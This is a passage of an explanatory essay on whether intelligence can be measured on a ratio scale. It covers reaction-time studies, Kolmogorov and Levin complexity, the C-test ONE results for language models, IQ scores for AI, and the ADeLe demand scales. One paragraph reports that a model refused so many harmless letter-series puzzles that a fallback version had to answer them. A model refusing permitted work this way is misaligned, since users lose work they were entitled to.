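The study continued with younger groups. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports results for 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 and 69. Participants used a small box with a screen and five buttons. In the simple test, they pressed the middle button as soon as a zero appeared, 20 times. In the choice test, they rested two fingers of each hand on the other four buttons and pressed whichever matched the digit on the screen, 40 times. They also took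 a test of 65 verbal and numerical questions.

| Age | Average simple reaction (ms) | Correlation with test score | Average four-choice reaction (ms) | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 | −0.27 | 539 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 318 | −0.30 | 623 | −0.47 |
| 69 | 354 | −0.32 | 729 | −0.53 |

These are substantial correlations for such a simple task, though the intelligence test had a ten-minute limit and so rewarded speed as well.

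The results also allow the kind of calculation Jensen wanted, and it doesn't support his law. Among the 30-year-olds, the standard deviation was 74 milliseconds for simple reactions, or 26% of the average, and 72 milliseconds for the more complex choice reactions, or 13%. One pair of tasks can't refute the law, and some of the spread in simple reactions was measurement error.

### Why the unit does not carry over

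A person who reacts in half the time isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, as the data from the 30-year-olds show. On the simple test, a person one standard deviation slower than average takes 364 milliseconds and a person one standard deviation faster takes 216, a ratio of 1.7. On the choice test, the times are 611 and 467 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.3. Both tests measure time on a ratio scale, and both correlate with intelligence. If their ratios were also ratios of intelligence, the same difference in rank would make the faster person both 1.7 and 1.3 times as intelligent.

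Zero milliseconds may not be the right zero point for mental work either, because nerve signals and muscle movement take up part of any reaction time. Der and Deary found that simple reactions had a floor just above 200 milliseconds. If we treat the first 200 milliseconds as unavoidable and subtract them, the times of 364 and 216 milliseconds become 164 and 16, and their ratio rises from 1.7 to about 10.

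Stronger correlations wouldn't solve this. The length of a thermometer's mercury column is on a ratio scale and follows temperature almost perfectly, but a column twice as long does not mean twice the temperature. Moving the zero of either scale leaves the correlation unchanged, as it does with IQ and school grades.

Speed can also change without a matching change in other abilities. Deary and Ritchie, writing for the British Academy, report that processing speed declines faster with age than any other cognitive ability. A computer program run on a processor twice as fast gives the same answers in half the time, so its accuracy doesn't change.

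To carry the unit over, psychologists would need a law that gives intelligence as a function of reaction time, as the theory of heat engines gave temperature as a ratio of two amounts of heat. Der and Deary plotted reaction times against intelligence test scores. Simple reaction times followed a curve, falling more steeply at the low end of the scores, while choice reaction times followed something close to a straight line. But the test scores have no established equal steps, so renumbering them could turn the straight line into a curve and the curve into a straight line. De Luc had the same difficulty when he tested his thermometers.

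## Measuring intelligence in bits, 1998–2026

Every mental test described so far relies on people's answers to determine how hard a question is. Binet counted the children of each age who could do a task, and Rasch estimated difficulty from right and wrong answers. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can answer yet, which are the ones needed to test future AI systems. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have tried to calculate difficulty in bits from the question itself.

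### The shortest program for a series

A series of 1,000 letters that alternates between a and b takes about 4,700 bits to list letter by letter, because one letter out of 26 carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. The instruction "print ab 500 times" produces the same series and is far shorter. A series of 1,000 letters drawn at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list.

In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov turned this idea into a definition. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a series is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, so the definition must also specify a reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. The machine must be universal, meaning that with a suitable translator it can run any program written for another computer.

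Complexity gives a reason to mark one continuation of a series as correct. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 seems to continue with 10. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. We prefer 10 because "2k" is a much simpler rule.

No program can calculate K for every series. To be sure that a short program doesn't produce a series, one may have to wait for it to finish, but some programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which.

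### Why one more bit doubles the search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method of searching for programs that leads to a different measure. Levin complexity, Kt, adds the running time to the length:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes),

for whichever program makes this sum smallest.

Suppose two programs both produce the series a, d, g, j, m. One is 10 bits long and takes 16 steps, and the other is 12 bits long and takes 2 steps. If we don't know either program, we can look for one by trying every string of bits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and running each for 16 steps takes 16,384 steps. There are 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and running each for 2 steps takes 8,192. We would find the longer program with half the effort. Its Kt is 12 + 1 = 13, and the shorter program's is 10 + 4 = 14.

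In general, finding a program of length ℓ that runs for τ steps takes about 2^ℓ × τ steps of searching, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. Making the program one bit longer doubles the number of candidates and adds one bit to this sum, as does doubling the running time. A series that is ten bits harder therefore takes about a thousand times as much searching.

Levin's search divides its time among all possible programs, so it needs no prior knowledge of the problem. No other method can beat it by more than a constant factor, though that factor may be enormous.

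### The original C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used these ideas to design an intelligence test, the C-test (the C stood for comprehension). They generated letter series with programs for a very simple imaginary computer. To calculate each series' difficulty, they tried programs in order and used the shortest one they found that produced the series.

They also required each series to be "unquestionable", meaning that no program of similar length continues it differently. The series a, b, c, a passes, because all the short programs that fit it continue with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails, because two rules of about equal length fit it but continue it differently. Writing the nth letter n times gives c next, while writing one a and then each later letter twice gives d.

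Hernández-Orallo developed the test further in a 2000 paper. He also gave series of this kind to people, whose results correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But the difficulty of each series came from the programs and did not depend on people's results.

The simple computer contained no information about the world, which limits the patterns it can describe in few bits. For example, most English speakers can continue m, t, w, t, f with s because these are the initials of the days of the week. A computer without the names of the days stored in it would have to list the letters.

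### Rewards from every environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that covers more than series. They rejected IQ as a model because it compares an individual with a group, and some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude while the average machine keeps changing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object similarly to a "machine intelligence quotient" because AI systems have no species or uniform population from which to calculate one.

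Legg and Hutter describe an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

Their measure combines an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

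Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and Σ is the sum over all environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32. This weighting favours agents that expect simple explanations to be true.

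The result, called universal intelligence, is a weighted average of rewards and has no natural unit. Suppose one agent expects a reward of 0.8 in the 3-bit environment and 0.4 in the 5-bit one, and a second agent expects 0.4 and 1. Counting only these two environments, the first scores 0.1125 and the second 0.081, a ratio of 1.4. But the size of a reward is a convention; chess tournaments, for example, count a draw as half a win, while football leagues count it as a third. If we square the rewards, each agent still outperforms the other in the same environment as before, but the ratio of their scores becomes 1.7. The score also has an upper limit, so no agent can be twice as intelligent as one that scores more than half that limit.

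An environment can also be complex without being difficult, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. They imagine a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is uncomputable. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a version that people could run. Their test gives more weight to complex environments and adjusts to the agent's level. It can be stopped at any time to give an approximate score, which is still an average of rewards.

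### The choice of reference machine

All of these measures depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters for very long series, but it can reverse the order of two series with low complexity. If the translator is 100 bits long, two series with complexities of 20 and 40 bits on the first machine could have complexities of 90 and 10 bits on the second. The change can vary from one series to another, so a fixed formula can't convert values between machines the way it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

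The problem is worse for universal intelligence, where an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity in bits. If a new machine reduces an environment's complexity from 30 bits to 2, the environment's weight rises from about one in a billion to a quarter. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that repeats the same action forever, there is a universal machine under which it gets nearly the highest possible score. They also proved that the agent with the highest possible score under one machine scores close to the minimum under another.

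Machines chosen for this purpose do seem contrived, but the theory gives no criterion for which machines are natural.

### Language models as reference machines

For his 2026 test, C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo made the practical choice to use language models as the reference machines. These models have absorbed much of the knowledge that people use to recognise patterns. The program is a rule written in ordinary English, which the model runs by reasoning in text.

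A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A description with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. C-test ONE measures this probability after the model has read the start of the series, so a description only has to supply what the series doesn't already show. Running time is the number of tokens the model uses.

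One of the test's series alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on. The first thirteen terms show only four tastes. Without help, Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrongly went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes" didn't help. With the 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes", the model got all of the next twenty terms right, using 1,184 tokens. The token count adds log₂ 1,184 ≈ 10.2 bits to the hint's 31.6, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits.

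Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the series, which then had to pass three checks:

1. Gemini had to get the same series when it ran the rule repeatedly.
2. Every rival rule that fitted the visible terms but continued differently had to be clearly more expensive than the intended one. For Qwen3-14B, the margin was 20.6 bits, the cost of adding an exception to a rule.
3. The reference machine had to produce the right continuation from some description. Hernández-Orallo calls such a series certified.

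Of 151 series, 107 passed the first check. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these passed the second and 51 passed the third. Using the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference instead certified 32 series, and using Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning certified 38.

A weak model can certify a series that strong models can't solve, because following a rule is easier than discovering it. In one series the names of snooker balls appear with numbers: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The rule is to multiply the term's position by the ball's value, square the product, add up its digits, add the position, reverse the digits, and halve the result if it is even. Qwen3-14B could follow this rule only when given it in full, so the difficulty is 303 bits. None of the models Hernández-Orallo tested continued the series correctly.

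### What twelve models scored

He tested twelve models, from the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had three attempts at every series and had to get the next five terms right. Models succeeded less often on series with a higher Kt, with a correlation of −0.79 over the 51 series (95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67).

| Difficulty (bits) | Number of series | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
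|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This is a good result for a measure that uses none of the models' answers, although simpler measures do almost as well. The number of characters in the rule that Gemini first wrote correlates with success at −0.68. Kt without the running time correlates at −0.78, so including time adds almost nothing. Running time never contributes more than about 14 bits in this test. The results support description length as a measure of difficulty, but they hardly test Levin's formula.

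The other reference machines gave weaker correlations, −0.72 for Phi-4-reasoning and −0.53 for Qwen3-8B. The number of bits for a single series can also vary widely between machines. "o-1, o-2, o-3", the pay grades of American military officers, takes 66 bits with Qwen3-14B and 8 with Phi-4-reasoning. A running total based on the daily Islamic prayers, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 19, takes 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4-reasoning.

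The difficulties are also upper bounds, since an untried description may take fewer bits. In another series, each term is the first three letters of a reversed month name followed by a number, such as yra1, yra2 and hcr3. Its difficulty of 50.3 bits comes from the hint "Month names reversed". The hint "Months spelled backwards" takes about two fewer bits and would probably have worked, but it was never tried in the search. Two of the ten hardest series have high values partly because the successful description spells out a list, such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two on most attempts.

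The top of the scale therefore rests on very little evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten hardest series in most of its attempts at each, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%.

The scores also depend on how Hernández-Orallo ran the models. He counted refusals and unfinished replies as failures, and nearly a quarter of the replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 hit the token limit before giving an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused so often that he used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which gave about two fifths of the replies.

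### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo fits a curve to each model's results and defines its ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If these abilities are on a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only multiply them by a constant, as converting from kelvin to Rankine does.

His results are close to this. The abilities of the twelve models correlate at 0.985 or higher between any two of the three machines. Straight lines fitted to the pairs have intercepts of only 7, 1 and −3 bits, and the uncertainty on each includes zero. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and Phi-4-reasoning gives about the same values as Qwen3-14B.

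The agreement is looser for individual models. The abilities below are the midpoints between the difficulties at which each model's fitted curve passes two thirds and one third:

| Model | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 159.5 | 238.5 | 151.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 120.5 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 124.5 | 98 |

Depending on the machine, GPT-5.6 Sol has between 1.8 and 2.0 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2.1, 1.9 or 1.5 times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The hardest series that Qwen3-8B certified is at 190 bits, so the Qwen3-8B value for GPT-5.6 Sol is an extrapolation.

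The three machines are also not fully independent, because they draw on the same collection of series and the same answers. Two very small models score near zero on every machine, which helps pull the fitted lines towards zero. Without those two, the correlations fall to between 0.94 and 0.98, and the lines become less certain.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the steps are equal. If every ability measured with Qwen3-8B were exactly 1.46 times the same ability measured with Qwen3-14B, we could still square all the abilities, as with Ida's and Otto's in Rasch's model. The factor would become 2.13 and the line would still pass through zero, so we can't use this check to tell the original scale from the squared one.

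Levin's theory offers a separate argument for equal steps, because each bit doubles the search. But this applies to a solver that tries every possible program, which a language model that recognises the days of the week doesn't do. Bits can also exaggerate the difficulty of a series with separate parts. If two interleaved series each take 2²⁰ steps to work out, searching for both rules at once takes 2⁴⁰ steps, but separating the series first reduces this to 2²¹. Bits can understate the difficulty of a series based on a cryptographic code, because the rule may be short and quick to run even though the terms reveal almost nothing about it. Hernández-Orallo notes that his reference machines can't run such codes, which keeps those series out of the test.

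Zero bits means that the reference machine continues the series with no description and in a single token, so the zero depends on our choice to count tokens. If we counted arithmetic operations instead, every difficulty and every ability would rise by about 35 bits, because a model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion operations for each token. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would then be 1.6 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, down from 1.8. Levin's theory gives no basis for choosing between the two counts, because it ignores constant factors in the search, and each such factor adds a constant number of bits. The theory therefore doesn't give a ratio scale by Stevens's check.

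Of the four conditions for a unit, C-test ONE comes closest to meeting the first, a definition that doesn't depend on a particular population. The difficulty of a series stays the same when better AI systems appear, as long as someone keeps a copy of the reference machine. But the bits depend on what that machine learned from human writing, and the series are in English and draw mainly on Western culture. Another condition is that instruments agree, and they agree well on the ranking of models but only roughly on their ratios. The other two conditions, a true zero and equal steps, remain unproven.

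Hernández-Orallo presents the comparison of machines only as an empirical check, not as one of the paper's research questions. He suggests comparing abilities with the computing used to train and run the models, which could test the steps against a quantity that already has units. He also plans to move beyond series to tasks such as small games, because continuing a series is a narrow sample of what AI systems do. No people have taken C-test ONE, so its bits can't yet be used to compare AI systems with humans.

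## Placing AI systems on scales made from human populations, 2003–2026

A direct way to compare AI systems with people is to give the systems a test that people have already taken. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program written as a third-year undergraduate project at Monash University. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests.

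### An average IQ from a student project

The program could answer two main types of question. One asks for a missing letter or number in a series. The program checked whether the series followed from adding a constant (7, 10, 13, 16), multiplying by a constant (3, 6, 12, 24) or applying one of a few other rules, such as adding the last two terms. The other type asks for a prefix or suffix that completes several words, which the program looked for using its word list. For every type it couldn't handle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score they would expect from random guessing.

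In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to submit their systems to real IQ tests. He offered to design the tests with the journal's editorial board and other specialists. The challenge had two levels. In the second, programmers would not know the types of test in advance, and Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed that level. He doubted that anyone would try soon.

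Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the student's program had already made a start. They agreed that psychologists could assemble questions that the average person answers correctly and the program gets wrong. But questions chosen this way would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Reading distorted letters separates people from programs without measuring much intelligence, and designers need a new puzzle whenever programs learn to solve the old one.

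### Why the same score can mean different things

Completing a series is a good test for people because those who do it well tend to do well on many other mental tasks. Psychologists attribute this pattern to a general factor, g, and call a task's correlation with g its g loading. Charles Spearman, who proposed the factor, argued that the choice of tasks in a test hardly matters as long as they correlate with g.

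The student's program had no such connection between series and other tasks. It completed series using rules someone had programmed, and it could do almost nothing else. An adult with the same IQ could also follow directions to a station or explain a joke. IQ tests don't measure most such abilities because nearly everyone who takes the tests has them.

We can't fix this by picking the tasks with the highest g loadings, because loadings describe the people who took the test, and machines may not follow the same pattern. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that series completion has a high loading in people, yet a simple program can do it, while reading distorted text probably has a low loading and was hard for the programs of the time. Difficulty has the same problem, since a programmer could write a machine that fails the questions people find easy and passes the ones they find hard.

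Published IQ scores for machines have varied with the type of question. Gizmag, a technology magazine, reported a claimed IQ of 150 for a program by Claes Strannegård and colleagues in Gothenburg that solved non-verbal puzzles. A few years later, MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result* (2015) reported on ConceptNet, an AI system that had taken the verbal part of a children's test. Its score was about average by the norms for four-year-olds and below average by the norms for older children. The norms depend on a child's age, so there is no basis for choosing which ones apply to a computer program.

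In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if we somehow knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. We wouldn't even know that it had the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might be a collection of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions. An IQ of 6,455 is also about 424 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number with nearly 39,000 digits.

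People still publish IQ scores for AI models. The journalist Maxim Lott's website, Tracking AI, gives models the 35 visual puzzles of an online test from Mensa Norway, describing the pictures in words for models that can't see them. He uses the test's human norms to convert the number of correct answers into an IQ. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on this test, but only 116 on a similar test that had never been online. The models may have seen the public puzzles or their answers in training. Differences between the two tests could also explain part of the gap. The scores show that o3 answered more of these puzzles than most people can, but they can't show that o3 has the other abilities of a person with an IQ of 116 or 136.

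### Percentiles, a percentage and descriptions

Later designs cover more kinds of task than an IQ test does. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) A "competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They placed chatbots such as ChatGPT at "emerging", below all of these levels.

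These levels are ordinal, and they depend on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues would judge English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English, and the same essays would rank at a higher percentile among all adults.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave each AI system a percentage score. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human abilities vary together. They divided cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory. A system that scored 100% would match a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored just under 60%.

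GPT-5 has about twice the marks of GPT-4, but this ratio depends on giving every area equal weight. Suppose one model has 8 marks for knowledge and 2 for memory, and another has 9 and 8. The second model's total is 1.7 times the first's, but only 1.35 times if knowledge counts three times as much as memory. The theory of human abilities groups those that vary together in people, but it doesn't determine how many marks each should carry. A total also hides gaps, since a system could score 50% with half marks in all ten areas, or with full marks in five and none in the other five.

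The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas, from language to robotics, with five levels in each and a written description of every level. Level 5 represents the full range of human ability in that area. Experts choose the description that best fits current systems, and in the 2025 report they rated those systems at level 3 for language. A policymaker can read what a level 3 system does and doesn't do, which is more informative than a percentile. But the levels are only ordinal, like those of Morris and colleagues.

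### Eighteen scales of demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, first rate the questions, then infer AI systems' abilities from their answers. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales for what a question requires. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, meaning how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need.

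A written guide for each scale describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated 900 cases and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and the researchers' agreement with one another before the meeting was 0.83.

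To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions where no other demand is higher. As in C-test ONE, the model's ability is the level at which a fitted curve, here a logistic one, crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

This ability estimate depends less than an average score on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the test repeated each level 5 question 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its estimated ability of 4.3. The estimate also doesn't use other models' results, so adding a new model can't change the scores of old ones, whereas new recruits can change a norm group.

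The ratings help to predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the questions' demand levels and the model's results. In a later summary, writing as the ADeLe Team, they report how often the predictor gave a random question the model got right a higher chance of success than a random one it got wrong, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure was 88% on new questions from familiar tasks and 85% on unfamiliar tasks.

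They also compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with those they do measure, judging by what their questions require. For each benchmark, they calculated the overlap as a share of all the abilities in either group. The highest overlap was 40%, and nine of the 14 benchmarks had none. So even a test designed for machines may not measure what its name suggests.

The ADeLe Team prefer their method to the OECD's because it uses models' results rather than experts' judgment, though they accept that the OECD's levels are simpler for policymakers. All 15 models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and the team acknowledge that much stronger ones have appeared since. This matters because the difficulty ratings stop at 5, so if a model still succeeds more than half the time on the hardest questions, its ability score depends on how far the curve is extended past that level.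 The team's graphs extend to level 10.

### Is level 4 twice level 2?

In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues call these ratio scales. Zero means no demand, and a question at level 6 is meant to have twice the demand of one at level 3. They explain that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success.

Their own curves don't behave this way, because the log-odds on a logistic curve fall by the same amount with each level. If Llama's curve has a slope of 1, its log-odds in natural science are 4.3 minus the level of the question. Doubling the level from 2 to 4 then takes the log-odds from 2.3 to 0.3, which divides them by almost eight. Doubling it from 3 to 6 takes them from 1.3 to −1.7, whereas halving them would give 0.65.

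If the log-odds halved whenever the level doubled, they would have to equal some constant divided by the level. But a positive constant divided by the level never reaches zero, and a 50% chance means log-odds of zero. The model's success rate would therefore never fall to 50%, and the model would have no ability score.

The volume scale has a simpler problem, which is that its ratios depend on the unit of time. Zhou and colleagues define volume as proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. With base 10 and time in minutes, a 10-minute task has a volume of 1 and a 100-minute task has a volume of 2. With time in seconds, the volumes are 2.8 and 3.8. The difference is still 1, but the ratio drops from 2 to 1.4, so this is an interval scale.

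The other argument for a ratio scale is based on how many people reach each level. Zhou and colleagues matched the knowledge levels roughly to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. Using statistics on how many people reach each stage, they judged that about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on. They applied this as a rule of thumb to all 18 scales, so that about the same share of people would reach a given level on each.

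They also define a level 4 question more exactly, as one that at least one person will answer in 95% of random groups of 10,000 people. This rule requires about 3 people in 10,000 to be able to answer the question. The rule of thumb requires 10 in 10,000, so the two rules differ by about half a level.

### A level as a share of humanity

Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, made the connection to human populations explicit. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its level is

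L = −log_B(p).

With each level, the share of people who can answer a question shrinks by a factor of B, the base. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. A question that only one person in 8.2 billion can answer is at level 9.9.

They describe the original ADeLe rule as log_B(√B/p), which makes every level higher by exactly one half. The one-in-10 rule of thumb makes it higher by one. The three versions give:

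| Share who succeed | −log₁₀(p) | log₁₀(√10/p) | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| One in 8.2 billion | 9.9 | 10.4 | 10.9 |

The hardest question has 9.9 times the level of the easiest in the first version, 6.9 times in the second and 5.5 times in the third. The questions have the same order and spacing in all three versions, so by Stevens's check the data don't establish a ratio scale of difficulty.

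A defender could reply that only the first version puts zero in a sensible place, at questions that everyone can answer. With that zero, the ratios have a meaning. Since 1% of people can answer a level 2 question, the chance that two people picked at random both can is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. That is also the chance that one person picked at random can answer a level 4 question, so in this sense level 4 is twice level 2.

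But this ratio measures rarity, not ability. The invented horses from the IQ calculation deliver 746 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 75. On a normal curve, 10% of them can deliver 842 watts, 1% can deliver 920, and one in 8.2 billion can deliver 1,221. Tasks that require these powers would be at levels 1, 2 and 9.9. The last task's level is 9.9 times the first's, but it requires only 1.45 times the power.

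Success at a task can also be rare without the task being difficult. If 82 people know the name of a particular family's dog, a question about it is at level 8. A single guess at a three-digit code has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, which puts it at level 3, although guessing takes no skill. The formula can't distinguish these cases from difficult tasks because it uses only the share of people who succeed. ADeLe does rate guessing separately, and its guides can distinguish obscure facts from hard reasoning.

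A question's level also changes with the population. If better schools raise the share of people who can answer it from 1% to 2%, its level falls from 2 to 1.7, and so does the measured ability of an AI system that succeeds on such questions half the time. Romero and colleagues could fix the reference population at the year 2025, much as a test publisher keeps an old norm group. They compare their approach to choosing the average human foot as a unit and measuring other objects with it. But as with "mindpower", having a reference point doesn't make the steps on the scale equal.

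### Estimating what the world would score

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had to estimate the shares. They collected results from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for children of about 9 to 14
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests whose original sample of nearly 97,000 people had an average age of 26 and was about three quarters American
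- the UK Biobank health study, in which 168,415 people, recruited between the ages of 40 and 69, took a two-minute reasoning test
- ReliabilityBench, with 401 questions that 189 British and American residents answered

They then asked five language models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek v3.1, to estimate the results for the world's population. In one PISA question, students use a formula to work out how fast a man is walking, and 19% got it right. Each model is given the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and must estimate the chance that a random person in the world would answer correctly in 2025. The estimate must allow for age, education, health and how much people forget after school.

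Romero and colleagues could check the method only on a smaller version of the problem. They gave the models the success rate of one group, such as women or the students of one country, and asked for the rate among all test-takers, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the average error was between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model, which improved on the 6.8-point error from using the group's own rate as the estimate.

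On TIMSS, the models' estimates mostly didn't help. Their errors were between 12.1 and 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when using a country's own rate. They also correlated less well with the true rates, at 0.53 to 0.71 compared with 0.83. The correlation was 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in one that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues consider this difference useful as a measure of cultural distance, but a method meant to cover the whole world has to work in both groups.

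There is no true rate for the world population against which to check the models' estimates, and those estimates differ. On ICAR, the estimates from DeepSeek v3.1 differ from the test-takers' actual rates by 17 points on average, and those from Grok 3 by 34. If half the test-takers answer a question correctly and the models' estimates for the world are lower by these amounts, DeepSeek's estimate of 33% puts the question at level 0.5, and Grok's estimate of 16% puts it at level 0.8.

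Errors in estimating how many people can answer a question matter more when few can. If 1% can answer it and the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, the question's level drops from 2 to 1.4. Even accurate estimates from multiple-choice tests, such as ICAR and the Biobank test, provide little information about high levels, because people can guess correctly. If everyone guesses on a four-option question, about a quarter will be right, which puts the question at level 0.6 however hard it is. The tests therefore can't directly check what happens at level 4 or 5, where only one person in 10,000 or 100,000 should succeed.

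### Different steps for different abilities

Romero and colleagues used the estimates to check the original ADeLe levels. For each kind of demand, they plotted the ADeLe level against the level based on the estimated share of people who succeed, and fitted a line through the averages. If success became ten times rarer with each step up in ADeLe level, each line would have a slope of 1 and the base would be 10.

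The bases they found range from 1.3 to 32. We can also test the ratio claim by using the fitted lines to convert ADeLe's levels 2 and 4 to the new scale. For knowledge, the line is 0.71 times the ADeLe level plus 0.80, which puts level 2 at 2.22 and level 4 at 3.64, a ratio of 1.6.

| Demand | Base | New value of level 4 divided by new value of level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 2.2 |
| Attention | 17 | 1.9 |
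| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Because the bases differ, success at the same level isn't equally rare on every ADeLe scale. One more level of volume makes success 32 times rarer, but one more level of spatial reasoning hardly changes how rare it is. Romero and colleagues propose giving each scale its own base to correct this. That changes only the size of the unit, which can't correct the last column because the lines don't pass through zero. If ADeLe's levels and the new ones were ratio scales for the same quantity, every number in that column would be 2.

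These lines are uncertain, since each passes through at most five averages and the shares come from language models. For understanding other minds, the line slopes downwards, which would mean that people find more demanding questions easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few questions at levels 3 and 4. The results don't support treating the present levels as ratios, but they don't rule out a better version of either scale.

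### What "above human level" can mean

With good data, one could say that an AI system succeeds half the time on reasoning questions that only one person in 1,000 can answer. This is useful and more precise than "human level", which may refer to the average person, a graduate student or the best expert. It requires only the system's success rate and the share of people who succeed on the same questions, not a scale with a true zero or equal steps.

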